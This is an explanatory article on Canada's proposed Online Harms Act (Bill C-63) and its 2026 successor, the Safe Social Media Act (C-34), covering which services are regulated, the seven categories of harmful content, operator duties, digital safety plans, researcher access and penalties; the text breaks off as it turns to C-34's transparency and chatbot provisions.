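# Platform duties and the seven categories of harmful content in Canada's proposed Online Harms Act

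## The bill, its 2026 successor and the services they cover

The Online Harms Act was a proposed Canadian law that would have required large social media services to reduce their users' exposure to seven kinds of harmful content. It was Part 1 of Bill C-63, which the Liberal government introduced in the House of Commons on 26 February 2024 but Parliament never passed. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act of June 2026, revives most of the scheme and extends it to AI chatbots.

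Canada had no regulator for harmful content on social media when Bill C-63 appeared, and it still has none. Benmoussa, Chénier and colleagues explain in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-63* (2024), a Library of Parliament briefing for parliamentarians, that a platform was liable for a user's illegal post only if it knew about the post before publishing it or left it up after learning of it. The Criminal Code covered much of the worst material, including threats, hate propaganda and intimate images shared without consent. But it was enforced only through the courts, which Benmoussa and colleagues judged ineffective against the spread of such content.

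### From the 2021 proposal to Bill C-34

The government's first plan was much harsher than C-63. The Government of Canada's *Discussion guide* (2021) proposed rules for five kinds of content: terrorist content, content that incites violence, hate speech, intimate images shared without consent, and child sexual exploitation content. Platforms would have had to monitor their services for all five, using automated systems where reasonable. They would have had 24 hours to assess a post after a user flagged it, and to block it in Canada if it met a legal definition. They would also have had to notify police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service of certain posts.

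The public could comment from 29 July to 25 September 2021, a period that overlapped with a federal election campaign. According to *What We Heard*, the Government of Canada's summary of the results, it received 422 individual responses and 8,796 submissions from organized campaigns. Most respondents wanted some kind of federal law, but far fewer wanted the one proposed. Nearly all agreed that 24 hours was too short for a thoughtful decision, especially where the meaning of a post depends on context, and a significant majority expected platforms to remove too much to stay out of trouble. Some worried that platforms might instead dismiss flags too quickly, because the plan had no penalty for a wrong decision. Many complained that they could not tell which services the rules would cover, and asked for size thresholds so that small companies would not carry the same burden as Facebook.

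A panel of 12 experts, which the government set up in March 2022, instead recommended that platforms assess the risks on their own services, take steps against them and report on the results. C-63 largely followed that advice. It kept a 24-hour rule for only two kinds of content: child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate content, which includes realistic sexual deepfakes.

C-63 did not get far. The Parliament of Canada's *C-63, 44th Parliament, 1st session* record shows it stuck at second reading, the stage at which members debate a bill's principle, with the last debate on 23 September 2024. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament, and the bill died, as Lau recounts in *Canada's Online Harms Bill is Dead (Again)* (2025). Prorogation ends a session and, with it, the government bills that have not passed. (The Government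 of Canada's *Proposed Bill to address Online Harms* page attributes the bill's death to a "dissolution" that month, but dissolution, which leads to an election, came later.)

The rest of C-63 would have amended the Criminal Code to create a hate crime offence and raise the maximum sentences for hate propaganda. It would also have allowed complaints about online hate speech under the Canadian Human Rights Act and tightened the rules for internet companies reporting to police what the statute then called child pornography. Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced C-34 on 10 June 2026. It omits these measures and covers only platform regulation.

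### The three duties and the Commission

Both bills place three main duties on the operator, the person or company that runs a regulated service. The duty to act responsibly requires measures that reduce users' risk of encountering harmful content, which means only content in the seven categories. The duty to protect children requires design features that later regulations would specify. The duty to make certain content inaccessible requires operators to block child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate content for everyone in Canada. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, would write many of the detailed rules, check that operators comply, investigate complaints about those two kinds of content, and penalize operators that break the rules. Under C-63, the Commission would have had three to five full-time members. Cabinet (formally, the Governor in Council)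 would have appointed them for renewable terms of up to five years and could have removed them only for cause. It could have named the chair only after the Senate and the House of Commons approved the choice. C-63 also provided for an ombudsperson to support users and advocate for the public interest, and for an office to staff both bodies.

### Which services C-63 covered

Sections 2 to 6 of the Online Harms Act, in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-63* (2024), determine whether the duties apply to a service.

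The bill defines a social media service as any website or application that is accessible in Canada and whose "primary purpose" is to facilitate online communication among its users, across provincial or national borders, by letting them access and share content. The definition applies wherever the operator is located. The bill does not define "primary purpose", but a newspaper site with a comment section would most likely fall outside the definition because its main business is publishing news. Search engines also fall outside it, whereas the European Union's Digital Services Act covers them, as Benmoussa and colleagues point out.

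The bill expressly includes live streaming services and adult content services, which focus on letting users access and share pornography. Without that mention, the operator of a pornography site could have argued that its purpose was entertainment and not communication. Such sites had already drawn attention in Ottawa, where a House of Commons committee studied the problem after a 2020 *New York Times* investigation reported widespread child sexual abuse material on Pornhub and similar sites. Because the wording requires users to be able to share pornography, a studio that streams only its own films would not seem to qualify.

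A service is not a social media service if its users cannot communicate content to the public, meaning "a potentially unlimited number of users not determined by the user". This excludes any service where the sender always chooses who receives the content, however many people use it.

Under C-63, a social media service would have become a regulated service once it had a "significant number of users". The bill gave no number, whereas Germany's earlier platform law applied to platforms with more than two million users. Cabinet would have set the number by regulation, and could have set different numbers for different types of service. It would also have decided how to count users, which matters because registered accounts, monthly visitors and users in Canada can give very different totals for the same site. C-63 did answer the call for a size threshold, but a mid-sized company could not have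 told from the bill in 2024 whether it was covered. Operators would have had to give the Commission their user figures on request.

Cabinet could have designated a particular service below the user threshold if satisfied that there was "a significant risk that harmful content is accessible on the service". The Commission would have had to give the minister any relevant information on request.

The duties do not apply to private messaging features, even on a regulated service. A feature counts as private messaging if it lets users send content to a limited number of people they choose and does not also let them broadcast to an open-ended audience.

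Four examples show how the questions fit together.

A large video platform such as YouTube would be regulated. It lets users upload and watch one another's videos, which fits the definition well even if people visit mainly to be entertained. Anyone can see a public video, and any plausible size threshold would cover a platform that large.

A small forum with a reputation for violent or hateful posts also passes the first two tests but fails the size test. However bad the forum is, its operator owes no duties until cabinet makes a regulation that names it. This power is a sensible backstop but a slow one, because cabinet has to act forum by forum, and a forum that closes and reopens under another name might well need a new regulation.

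The size test does not apply to a messaging app that offers only one-to-one chats and invited groups. Its users cannot reach the public, so the app is outside the law even if it has tens of millions of them. If the app adds public channels that anyone can follow, the service as a whole is no longer excluded, and coverage depends on whether its primary purpose now meets the definition. If it does, the duties apply to the public channels but not to the private chats.

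The same split applies within a platform that has both public posts and direct messages, as most large social networks do. The operator's duties under the Act cover an intimate image posted publicly without the subject's consent, but not the same image sent by direct message to 20 of the victim's classmates. The sender may be committing a crime in both cases.

That gap was deliberate, and the 2021 consultation shows why the government kept it. Supporters of excluding private and encrypted communications argued that monitoring and takedown rules would create serious privacy and security risks there. A few respondents wanted at least notice and transparency rules for private services, and warned that a full exclusion would give companies a reason to build more closed platforms. Others asked whether large chat groups would count as private, which C-63 only partly resolves. A group that anyone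 can join through a public link looks public, because nobody has chosen the members. A group of 5,000 people whom an administrator has admitted one at a time is harder to classify, because the audience is limited but the member who posts did not choose it.

### What C-34 keeps and adds

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) repeats the definition of a social media service word for word. It also keeps the two express inclusions, the exclusion of services that cannot reach the public, the unspecified threshold and the power to designate smaller services, and it adds two other kinds of regulated service.

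The first addition is the chatbot service, an AI system, publicly available in Canada through a website or application, that holds conversations in natural language, gives adaptive and human-like responses, and generates content that its developer or operator has not fully scripted. It must also be "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as friendship, intimacy or therapeutic support. Because the test is what the system can be used for, a general-purpose assistant probably qualifies even if its maker sells it for writing code. A customer-service bot that picks from fixed replies does not. Cabinet could exempt systems that serve only a purpose listed in regulations. A chatbot service becomes regulated through a user threshold or through designation. The test for designation is looser than for social media, since it refers to "a significant risk of harm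 to individuals in Canada" and does not mention the seven categories.

The other addition is the online service, which C-34 defines very broadly as any website or application, other than a social media or chatbot service, that is accessible in Canada and lets users interact with it. The bill excludes sites whose primary purpose is selling, listing or advertising goods and services, and those that mainly provide directories, search results, maps or navigation.

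None of it is regulated automatically, however. The minister must first direct the Commission to analyse particular online services. The Commission must then report to cabinet that it is satisfied they pose a significant risk of harm to children, and recommend a category. Cabinet can create the category only after that, and a service within it must still meet a user threshold or be designated individually. Operators of these services would owe only the duty to protect children and a duty to be transparent.

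Gaming platforms are the obvious candidate for coverage. Miller has said publicly that he is interested in covering big ones like Roblox, as MediaPolicy.ca reports in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Players on these platforms talk to one another constantly, but an operator could argue that its platform falls outside the social media definition because the primary purpose is play. The online services route could cover gaming platforms without any change to the bill, but only after the Commission exists and has done its analysis, so an amendment that names them would be quicker.

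C-34 also rewrites the private messaging exclusion, which now applies to regulated social media services and regulated online services but does not mention chatbots. The omission is presumably intentional, because conversations with chatbots are nearly always one-to-one and an exclusion for private exchanges could have made most of the new chatbot rules ineffective. The wording is less clear about a chatbot built into a social network's direct messages. The chatbot may count as a separate service, while the messaging feature stays exempt.

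The Commission would still have three to five members, but the chair would also run its staff, and cabinet could appoint the chair without a vote in either House. Until the chair and at least two other members are in office, the chair alone "comprises the Commission" and may use all of its powers. One person whom Parliament never approved could therefore write binding rules for every regulated service in the country. The Commission must, however, publish proposed regulations and let operators and others comment. For some regulations, including those on design features for children, it must first consult the Privacy Commissioner.

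The interim arrangement is presumably meant to save time. During the House debate, the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited government estimates that appointing the regulator and issuing its first rules or guidance would take 12 to 18 months or more, as Geist reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). Geist, a critic of the bill, objects that it leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations. One MP defended that choice by saying that settling everything in the text would produce a 1,500-page bill, which Geist finds implausible. Geist has a point on coverage, because a user threshold would take only one line and neither bill gives a figure.

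### Where C-34 stands

The House debated C-34 at second reading in October 2026. By 5 November the bill was before the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Miller has since testified and repeatedly told members he was "open to amendments". According to MediaPolicy.ca, one day of public testimony remained as of 5 December, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals hold a majority, so opposition amendments will need the minister's support.

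## The seven categories of harmful content

Section 2 of C-63 defines the seven categories. Fraud, spam and political falsehoods, however damaging, count as harmful content only if they also fit one of these categories.

Each definition in the House of Commons of Canada text of C-63 describes what the content shows or says. Five of them also require a risk of harm "given the context in which it is communicated", so the same words can count as harmful content in one place and not in another. The harm must be likely in the hatred definition, but in the other four it is enough that the content "could" cause it. Some definitions also require that it be "reasonable to suspect" a bad purpose or a lack of consent. That is a low bar, but a rule that demanded proof would seldom apply, because a moderator looking at a nude photo can rarely know whether its subject agreed to the upload.

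| Category | What the content shows or says | Risk of harm | Purpose or consent | Change in C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual intimate content | A nude or sexually active person, real or convincingly faked | No test | Reasonable to suspect no consent; for real recordings, also an expectation of privacy | Adds "nearly nude"; new test for fakes |
| Child sexual abuse material | Eight kinds of material, from images of abuse to posts that identify a survivor | No test for most kinds | Reasonable to suspect a sexual purpose, for some kinds | Cruelty need not be sexual |
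| Content that induces a child to harm themselves | Advocates or counsels self-harm, disordered eating or suicide | Could cause a child to do it | No test | None |
| Content used to bully a child | Anything, alone or in aggregate | Could seriously harm a child's health | Reasonable to suspect an aim to threaten, intimidate or humiliate the child | None |
| Content that foments hatred | Detestation or vilification on a prohibited ground | Likely to foment the same in others | No test | None |
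| Content that incites violence | Actively encourages or threatens violence or property damage | Could lead to an act that could cause serious harm | No test | None |
| Content that incites violent extremism or terrorism | The same, where the act has a political, religious or ideological purpose | Could lead to an act that could cause serious harm | The act must aim to intimidate, denounce or compel | Renamed, rewritten and widened |

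### Intimate content

To count as non-consensual intimate content, a real photograph or video must show a person who is nude, exposing their sexual organs or anal region, or engaged in explicit sexual activity. It must also be reasonable to suspect that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when it was recorded and does not consent to the sharing. A news photo of naked cyclists at a public protest does not qualify because the cyclists had no reasonable expectation of privacy. A couple's private intimate video qualifies if someone posts it without their consent, even if they agreed to be filmed.

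C-63 also covers deepfakes, meaning recordings that falsely present a person in one of those states "in a reasonably convincing manner". No privacy test applies to deepfakes, since the scene never took place. The definition requires no evidence of harm for either kind of content and has no exception for journalism or art.

The House of Commons text of C-34 adds "nearly nude" to both parts of the definition without defining it. It also rewrites the deepfake test to cover an image made by any electronic or mechanical means if it shows an identifiable person and is "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person". This wording is tidier than C-63's, which referred to a "visual recording", because an image that AI software generates from scratch does not record anything.

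The new test may be narrower in one respect. C-63 would have covered a convincing sexual deepfake even if its caption said "AI-generated". Under C-34, the poster could argue that nobody who reads the caption will mistake the image for a real recording. "The depiction" is probably better read as the image alone, but the bill does not settle this. It should, because C-34 also requires operators to label synthetic content, which will make such captions common.

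The government has explained these changes only in general terms. According to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, the government reconvened its expert group in March 2026 to advise on issues that had emerged from "significant technological changes", including AI. The note does not mention near-nudity. The most likely explanation is that image generators can depict a real person in underwear as easily as nude, and C-63 would have covered only the nude images.

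### Child sexual abuse material

This category centres on images of a child, or of a person depicted as a child, in explicit sexual activity. The definition covers any visual representation, so it seems to include drawings and AI-generated images. Where it is reasonable to suspect a sexual purpose, the category also includes images of a child's sexual organs, written or audio descriptions of sexual activity with a child, and depictions of sexual touching or exposure. Under that test, a family's bath-time photo would count only in a context that suggests such a purpose, such as a forum where strangers trade it. Content that advocates, counsels or plans sex between an adult and a child also counts, unless the younger person is at least 16 and the other is less than two years older.

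The rest of C-63's definition goes beyond the usual sense of the term by including images of a child undergoing "cruel, inhuman or degrading acts of physical violence". An operator might have argued that the violence had to be sexual because the category's title refers to sexual victimization. C-34's only change to this category is to add "whether the acts are sexual in nature or not", which rules out that argument.

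Two further provisions protect survivors, possibly decades after the abuse. An excerpt from an abuse video, even one that shows only a face, counts if it is reasonable to suspect that sharing it perpetuates harm to the person who appears in it as a child. A post that is likely to reveal a person's connection to such material counts on the same condition. For example, a post might give a survivor's current name and workplace next to the title under which the video circulates.

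Both bills exclude images of explicit sexual activity, images of cruelty, excerpts and identifying posts if they have a legitimate purpose related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art. To be excluded, images of sexual activity or cruelty must also pose no undue risk of harm to children. For images of cruelty, it is enough that either the making or the sharing was legitimate, so a video that an abuser filmed can qualify when a lawyer or teacher uses it.

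The list of exempt purposes does not include journalism. News footage of soldiers beating a child fits the wording on cruelty, so a broadcaster would have to argue that its purpose was education or the administration of justice. It probably could, but this is one of the two categories that operators must block, so journalism is worth adding to the list.

### Self-harm and bullying

Content that induces a child to harm themselves is content that advocates self-harm, disordered eating or dying by suicide, or counsels a person to do one of these things, and that could, in context, cause a child to do so. An account of recovery from anorexia is not covered because it does not advocate anorexia. The author's intention is irrelevant, so someone who sincerely believes that extreme fasting is healthy is not exempt.

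The definition of bullying, by contrast, covers any content that could seriously damage a child's health, whether physical or mental, if one could reasonably suspect that its purpose is to threaten, intimidate or humiliate that child. A photo of a boy falling off his bicycle could qualify if classmates spread it to shame him, but not if his grandmother posts it out of affection.

The definition also covers pile-ons by including "an aggregate of content". If 300 pupils each leave one laughing emoji under that photo, the emojis together could do serious harm even though no single one could. An operator that reviews flags one comment at a time would miss the combined harm.

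### Violence and terrorism

Content that incites violence must actively encourage or threaten physical violence or property damage. It must also be capable, in context, of causing someone to commit an act that could cause serious bodily harm, endanger a life or seriously disrupt an essential service. A call to burn down cell towers qualifies, but a call to spray-paint them does not, because the paint would damage property without endangering anyone or disrupting the network. Because the definition uses "could" twice, a post can qualify even if violence is quite unlikely to follow.

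C-63 defines its terrorism category in almost the same way as incitement to violence. The act must have a political, religious or ideological purpose and must aim to intimidate or denounce the public, or to compel a person, government or organization to do something. The list of outcomes is the same, except that a serious risk to public health or safety replaces the disruption of an essential service. Nearly everything in the category would therefore also count as incitement to violence.

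C-34 makes it a much broader category, "terrorism or violent extremism content". The bill first defines an act of terrorism or violent extremism. This is still violence or property damage that has a political, religious or ideological purpose and could cause serious harm. C-34 drops the aim of denouncing the public and adds the aim of "undermining, weakening or destroying fundamental institutions or political, economic or social stability". The bill then lists what content can do in relation to such an act:

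- encourage, instruct or counsel someone to commit or facilitate it;
- threaten it or facilitate it;
- aim to recruit people to commit or facilitate such acts;
- offer or provide training, skills or expertise for it;
- encourage people to raise or provide money or other material benefits for it;
- promote it in a way that could reasonably be expected to encourage others.

C-63 required all terrorism content to be capable of causing someone to act. Under C-34, only promotion depends on the content's expected effect on its audience, so a fundraising appeal for an attack counts as terrorism content even if nobody is likely to give.

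The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* mentions content that aims to recruit people into terrorism or violent extremism among the harms users may encounter. This is a reasonable ground for a wider definition, since a violent group can recruit, train and raise money online without calling for a particular attack. The same page describes the seven categories as narrow, which is hard to accept for this category.

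In *Much Needed Online Safety Rules Must Not be Used as Backdoor* (2026), the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a Canadian coalition, opposes the change. It points out that the Criminal Code's definition of terrorism covers acts that intentionally cause serious harm, whereas C-34 covers acts that "could cause" it. It also objects that "social stability" is undefined and that C-34 omits the Criminal Code's protection for advocacy, protest and dissent. The coalition would rather rely on the category of incitement to violence, which does not require platforms to judge political motives.

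C-34 contains two safeguards. It excludes content with a legitimate purpose, "including" one related to the administration of justice, journalism, education or art. The word "including" leaves room for other purposes, perhaps advocacy, but as the coalition notes, someone has to decide what is legitimate, and the platform will make that decision first. The bill also excludes the activities of a state's military forces in their official duties. Unlike a similar exclusion in the Criminal Code, this one is not tied to international law.

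The coalition overstates the risk to peaceful protest, because an act must involve violence or property damage that could cause serious harm. A general strike does not qualify, however badly it hurts the economy. The problem is more serious for armed conflicts abroad. A post raising money for rebels against a dictatorship could be terrorism content, while one raising money for the dictator's army would not be.

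### Hatred

The definition of hatred is the same in both bills and has become one of the most disputed parts of C-34. The content must express detestation or vilification of an individual or group on a ground of discrimination prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. In context, it must also be likely to foment detestation or vilification on such a ground. Under both bills, it is not enough that a post expresses disdain or dislike, or merely "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends".

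Critics say this leaves out a crucial word, "extreme". In *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the criminal offence of wilfully promoting hatred, and read "hatred" as an "intense and extreme" emotion clearly linked to vilification and detestation. Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2026), which became law on 18 June 2026, puts that definition into the Criminal Code almost word for word. The Conservatives want C-34 to use it too.

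The Canadian Constitution Foundation, a civil liberties group, suspects bad faith. Its *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* accuses the government of trying again to introduce a weaker definition, after first proposing one in C-9 and giving way to objections. The timing gives this some support. The House passed C-9 with the stronger wording on 25 March 2026, according to Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026), and C-34 followed 11 weeks later. But C-34 copies its definition from C-63, so the drafters may simply have reused the old text.

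MediaPolicy.ca replies that C-34 is not criminal law. It sends nobody to jail and does not require platforms to remove hate speech. They only have to address it in their safety plans, most likely by no longer recommending it. Taylor Owen of McGill University asked Conservative members of the heritage committee, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?"

This does not dispose of the objection, because the "extreme" standard also applies outside criminal law. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott* (2013) concerned a provincial human rights code and four flyers, two of which attacked the presence of homosexuality in public schools. The court set three rules for reading "hatred" in such laws:

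1. The test is objective: whether a reasonable person who knows the context would think the expression exposes the group to hatred.
2. Hatred covers only "extreme manifestations" of the emotion that the words "detestation" and "vilification" describe.
3. What matters is the likely effect on the audience. Repugnant ideas are not enough, and the author's intention is irrelevant.

The court also struck out the part of the Saskatchewan code prohibiting expression that "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity of" people on a prohibited ground. Those words covered expression that fell short of hatred, and they limited free expression without justification.

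*Whatcott* also gives the bill's defenders a better argument than the one about jail. The court used the words "detestation" and "vilification" to describe extreme hatred, and C-34 uses both. The bill also requires a likely effect on others and excludes mere disdain and offence, so a judge would probably interpret it as covering only extreme hatred.

But moderators, not judges, will make the first decision, and the case shows how hard that is even for lawyers. The tribunal found that all four flyers broke the law, the Court of Appeal found that none did, and the Supreme Court found that two did. The Canadian Constitution Foundation lists what the courts call "hallmarks of hatred", which include describing a group as subhuman and labelling its members "liars, cheats, criminals and thugs". The first is easy to recognize, but the second also appears in many ordinary political rants. The Foundation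 expects platforms that fear fines to block content when in doubt.

Adding "extreme" to C-34 would therefore be sensible. If courts would read the word in anyway, the amendment would not narrow the bill, and it would give moderators a clearer instruction. Benmoussa and colleagues record that a House committee called in 2019 for a definition consistent with the Supreme Court's decisions, and the amendment would follow that advice. Copying the whole C-9 definition is harder to justify, because that definition refers to vilification "and" detestation where C-34 has "or", and Parliament wrote it for crimes that carry prison sentences.

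### Four posts under both bills

A joke that presents a religion's followers as gullible fools is contemptuous, and many of them will find it humiliating. It is not harmful content under either bill, because contempt and humiliation alone do not amount to detestation or vilification. A joke about the religion's doctrines is even further from the definition, which protects people, not beliefs. A joke about believers could count as harmful content if it casts them as vermin and appears on a page that blames them for the country's problems.

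C-63 would not have covered a realistic deepfake of a named woman in her underwear as intimate content, because she is neither nude nor exposed nor engaged in sexual activity. Under C-34 she is probably "nearly nude", and the image is non-consensual intimate content if viewers are likely to take it for a real photograph and it is reasonable to suspect that she did not consent. Swimwear is a harder case. A real beach photo would usually fail the privacy test, but that test does not apply to deepfakes, so a fake holiday picture of a politician in swimwear might count even though a genuine one would not.

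A post that praises anorexia and gives tips for hiding weight loss is most likely harmful content under both bills, even if its heading is "adults only". The definition covers counselling "a person" of any age, and the test is whether the post could cause a child to develop an eating disorder. The heading makes little difference on an open platform that many teenagers use. In a group that reliably keeps minors out, the post might fall outside the category, although it would be just as dangerous to the adults who read it.

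The last post invites young men to join a violent extremist group and includes a flag, a slogan and a contact address, but it does not urge them to do anything else. C-63 probably would not have covered it, because the post neither encourages nor threatens violence. C-34 covers it if it is meant to recruit people to carry out or assist terrorist or extremist violence. The group could claim that it wants members for its marches, not its attacks, and a platform would have to judge that claim from the group's record. If the same invitation came from a drug gang with no political, religious or ideological purpose, it would not be terrorism content under either bill.

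## The duty to act responsibly, user reporting tools and digital safety plans

Both bills deal with most harmful content through one general obligation. Section 55 of C-63, in the House of Commons of Canada text, requires an operator to implement measures that are "adequate to mitigate the risk" of users encountering harmful content on its service. A single hateful post does not put the operator in breach. It breaks the rule only if its measures as a whole are not good enough, which the Commission would judge by five factors:

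- how effectively the measures reduce the risk;
- the size of the service, including its number of users;
- the operator's technical and financial capacity;
- whether the measures discriminate on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act;
- any other factor that regulations add.

A small forum might therefore comply with a word filter and two volunteers who review every flagged post, while YouTube would need far more. The discrimination factor matters because filters make more mistakes with some groups' posts than with others. If a filter keeps deleting gay users' posts because they contain a reclaimed slur, that counts against the operator even if the filter also catches a lot of real abuse.

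Section 55 does not require measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". An operator could rely on this clause if the Commission wanted it to hold every comment for approval. But the clause limits only what the law requires, so an operator may still choose to remove far more than necessary. The clause also does not cover section 56, which requires operators to implement any specific measures set out in later regulations. The Commission must take freedom of expression into account when it writes regulations, but that is a weaker protection.

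The Government of Canada's published text of C-34 repeats the test, the factors and the limit almost word for word. Services can choose their own measures, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights* page, which suggests limiting how far content can be shared and adding warnings. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) supports the duty but counts 50 key decisions that C-34 leaves to be made later, 19 by cabinet and 31 by the Commission. One of these decisions is what operators must do about harmful content. Some vagueness is defensible, since a fixed list of measures would suit a small forum badly and soon be out of date. But operators will need guidance before the Commission starts to penalize them.

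### Tools for users

C-63 also requires specific tools, and C-34 retains all of them for social media. An operator must publish guidelines that set a standard of conduct on harmful content and describe what the operator does about it. Account holders must be able to block other account holders from finding or contacting them on the service.

Users must be able to easily flag content as a particular type of harmful content. Users probably include people without accounts, because the section on blocking refers specifically to users who have one. The operator must tell both the person who flagged the content and the person who posted it what action it took, or that it took none. It must not tell either of them about a report to the police.

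Operators must label harmful content that bots have made more prominent. The rule does not apply to the two categories that operators must block, or to content outside the seven categories, so a false election rumour repeated by 10,000 bots needs no label. The rule may have little effect in practice, because an operator that finds a hateful post boosted by bots will probably delete it rather than label it.

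Operators must also provide a resource person whom users can contact about harmful content or the operator's measures. This person can direct users to an internal complaints process, the Commission or the police, but the bill does not give the resource person power to overturn a decision.

The last requirement applies when an operator blocks everyone in Canada from accessing content that incites violence or terrorism. The operator must preserve the content and related data for one year, then destroy whatever it would not normally keep, unless a court order or a police preservation demand requires otherwise. Content that the operator stops before it appears is exempt, so better upload filters reduce the amount of evidence preserved for the police.

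### One bullying flag from start to finish

Suppose that classmates post the photo of a boy falling off his bicycle to shame him, and his sister flags it as bullying.

1. The operator tells the sister that it has received her flag.
2. Its staff or software assess the photo, by whatever method the operator has chosen.
3. The operator decides what to do. It may delete the photo, limit its sharing, add a warning or leave it alone.
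4. It notifies the sister and the classmate who posted the photo of its decision.
5. If the sister is unhappy, she can contact the resource person or write to the Commission. The Commission may inform the operator without identifying her, but it does not have to respond.
6. The operator counts the flag in its next digital safety plan.

C-63 sets no deadline for any of these steps. It also does not require the operator to remove the photo, even if the operator agrees that it is bullying. If the sister had flagged a nude image of her brother instead, the operator would have had 24 hours to dismiss the flag or block the image, and she could have made a formal complaint to the Commission. C-34 treats the two cases the same way.

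The objections raised in the 2021 consultation to a 24-hour removal rule would apply to a photo like this one, but a deadline for answering a flag would not require the operator to remove it. If the operator takes three weeks to reply, the whole school may have seen the photo by then. Regulations could probably set a time limit, but setting it in the bill would be more certain.

Notifying the poster also risks revealing that the sister flagged the content. The section on flagging neither requires nor expressly forbids the operator to name her, and in a small class the poster may guess even if it does not.

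### The digital safety plan

The digital safety plan, despite its name, is mostly a report on what an operator has already done. Regulations would set the period it covers. The table outlines the plan's main parts, using invented figures for an imaginary photo-sharing app.

| Part of the plan | What the app might report |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Bullying is the largest risk, mainly in comments on teenagers' photos |
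| Measures | A prompt that asks users to reconsider an insulting comment; fewer recommendations for repeat offenders |
| Effectiveness and indicators | Users who saw the prompt posted 12% fewer insults than users who did not |
| Staff and automation | 60 moderators, 5 of whom work in French; software makes 85% of decisions |
| Volume of harmful content | 70,000 items blocked before anyone saw them, 20,000 removed later and an estimated 30,000 missed |
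| Flags | 50,000 for bullying, with action on 11,000; half answered within 40 hours |
| Other dangerous content | 2,000 videos of a choking challenge removed |
| Internal research | Summary of a study of late-night scrolling and posts about dieting |
| Data inventory | A list of the datasets behind the figures, such as logs of moderation decisions |

The plan must also describe the user tools, the features that protect children and the concerns that users raised with the resource person. The entry for other dangerous content covers material that falls outside the seven categories but that the operator moderated because it could cause significant psychological or physical harm. This could alert the Commission early to dangers that no definition covers yet.

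The operator must give the Commission the full plan and publish a readable version on the service. Neither version may contain personal information. The public version can leave out the data inventory, trade secrets, and confidential financial, commercial, scientific or technical information. That last exception is broad, and an operator might use it to withhold its staffing numbers or the error rate of its filters.

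The figures in digital safety plans will be hard to compare between services. Bill C-63 does not generally require operators to search for harmful content, so a service that searches thoroughly will find more and may appear more dangerous than one that searches little. Each plan must also cover harmful content that the operator missed, but the bill's list of required contents does not include harmless posts that the operator removed by mistake.

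### Access for researchers

Researchers could use the data inventory to check an operator's claims. C-63 would have let the Commission accredit organizations, but not individuals, whose primary purpose is research, education, advocacy or raising awareness, if their work relates to the purposes of the Act. The Commission could give them the inventories that the public does not see. An accredited organization could then ask for specific data for a research project, naming the people who would use it and explaining how they would protect it. If the Commission agreed, it would order the operator to provide access. The operator could ask the Commission to change or cancel the order if it could not comply or if complying would cause undue hardship.

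A university could use this process to check whether the imaginary app's prompt really reduced insults by 12%. But the inventory excludes the content that users post, so the process would not give the university the comments. The inventory also does not have to list the data behind an operator's internal research, so if the app's study found that late-night scrolling harms teenagers, outsiders would see only the company's summary.

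C-34 removes advocacy and awareness groups from the list. The change may reassure companies that expect campaigners to search their data for embarrassing material. But it also excludes charities that mainly campaign against child abuse or hate, and some of them may know more about these subjects than most universities do.

### Penalties and lawful speech

Under C-63, the maximum penalty for a violation was 6% of the operator's gross global revenue or $10 million, whichever was greater. C-34 lowers the percentage to 3% but keeps the $10 million, so the change helps only larger companies. An operator with revenue of $50 billion would face a maximum of $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion. An operator with revenue of $100 million would face a maximum of $10 million under either bill, a tenth of its revenue. Both bills treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation.

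These penalties are upper limits, and the Commission must consider the nature of the violation, the operator's record and its ability to pay. C-63 also protected operators that could show due diligence. It reserved its highest fines, up to 8% of global revenue or $25 million, for offences such as defying an order of the Commission or misleading it, and inadequate measures alone were not an offence.

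The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF, 2026) argues that severe penalties and vague standards will lead platforms to remove lawful opinions. MediaPolicy.ca calls this worry "censorship-by-proxy". The government replies that the duty concerns the systems that recommend and amplify content, and that the bill does not require services to monitor or remove all harmful content.

The reply is right about individual posts. Leaving up a borderline joke about a religion does not itself violate the duty, because the duty applies to an operator's measures as a whole. Platforms also earn money from posts people want to see, which gives them a reason not to delete too much. The pressure to delete too much is much greater where a deadline applies to each post. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, makes that argument about the 24-hour rule for child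 sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate content.

But the general duty still favours removal. The Commission must consider how well an operator reduces exposure to harmful content, while its list of factors doesn't mention lawful posts removed by mistake. Deleting doubtful posts takes little effort and is easy to report as a success. People whose posts are deleted may not find out, because the operator has to notify them only if someone flagged the post. If software deletes a political rant as hateful before anyone flags it, neither bill requires a notice or an appeal.

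Limiting a post's amplification is less drastic than deleting it, and Taylor Owen is probably right that nobody has a right to be recommended. But on a service where an algorithm selects most of what people see, a post it never recommends may reach almost nobody. The JCCF's concern is therefore reasonable, although most moderation decisions would be less risky for operators under the bill than the size of the fines suggests. Notices and appeals for all removals would help, as would a factor that counts mistakes.

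C-34 already contains such a factor, but only for its new rule on synthetic content. Operators of social media services must take adequate measures, as far as is reasonable, to label synthetic content that meets criteria in regulations. The Commission must consider how well they label it, how well they avoid labelling other content by mistake, and whether detection is technically feasible. It would be easy to add the same protection against mistakes to the duty on harmful content, where an error can remove someone's post rather than just mislabel it.

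### Transparency and chatbots in C-34

C-34 moves the digital safety plan from the duty to act responsibly to a separate duty to be transparent. The bill can therefore require plans from online services that have no duty to act responsibly, such as gaming platforms.

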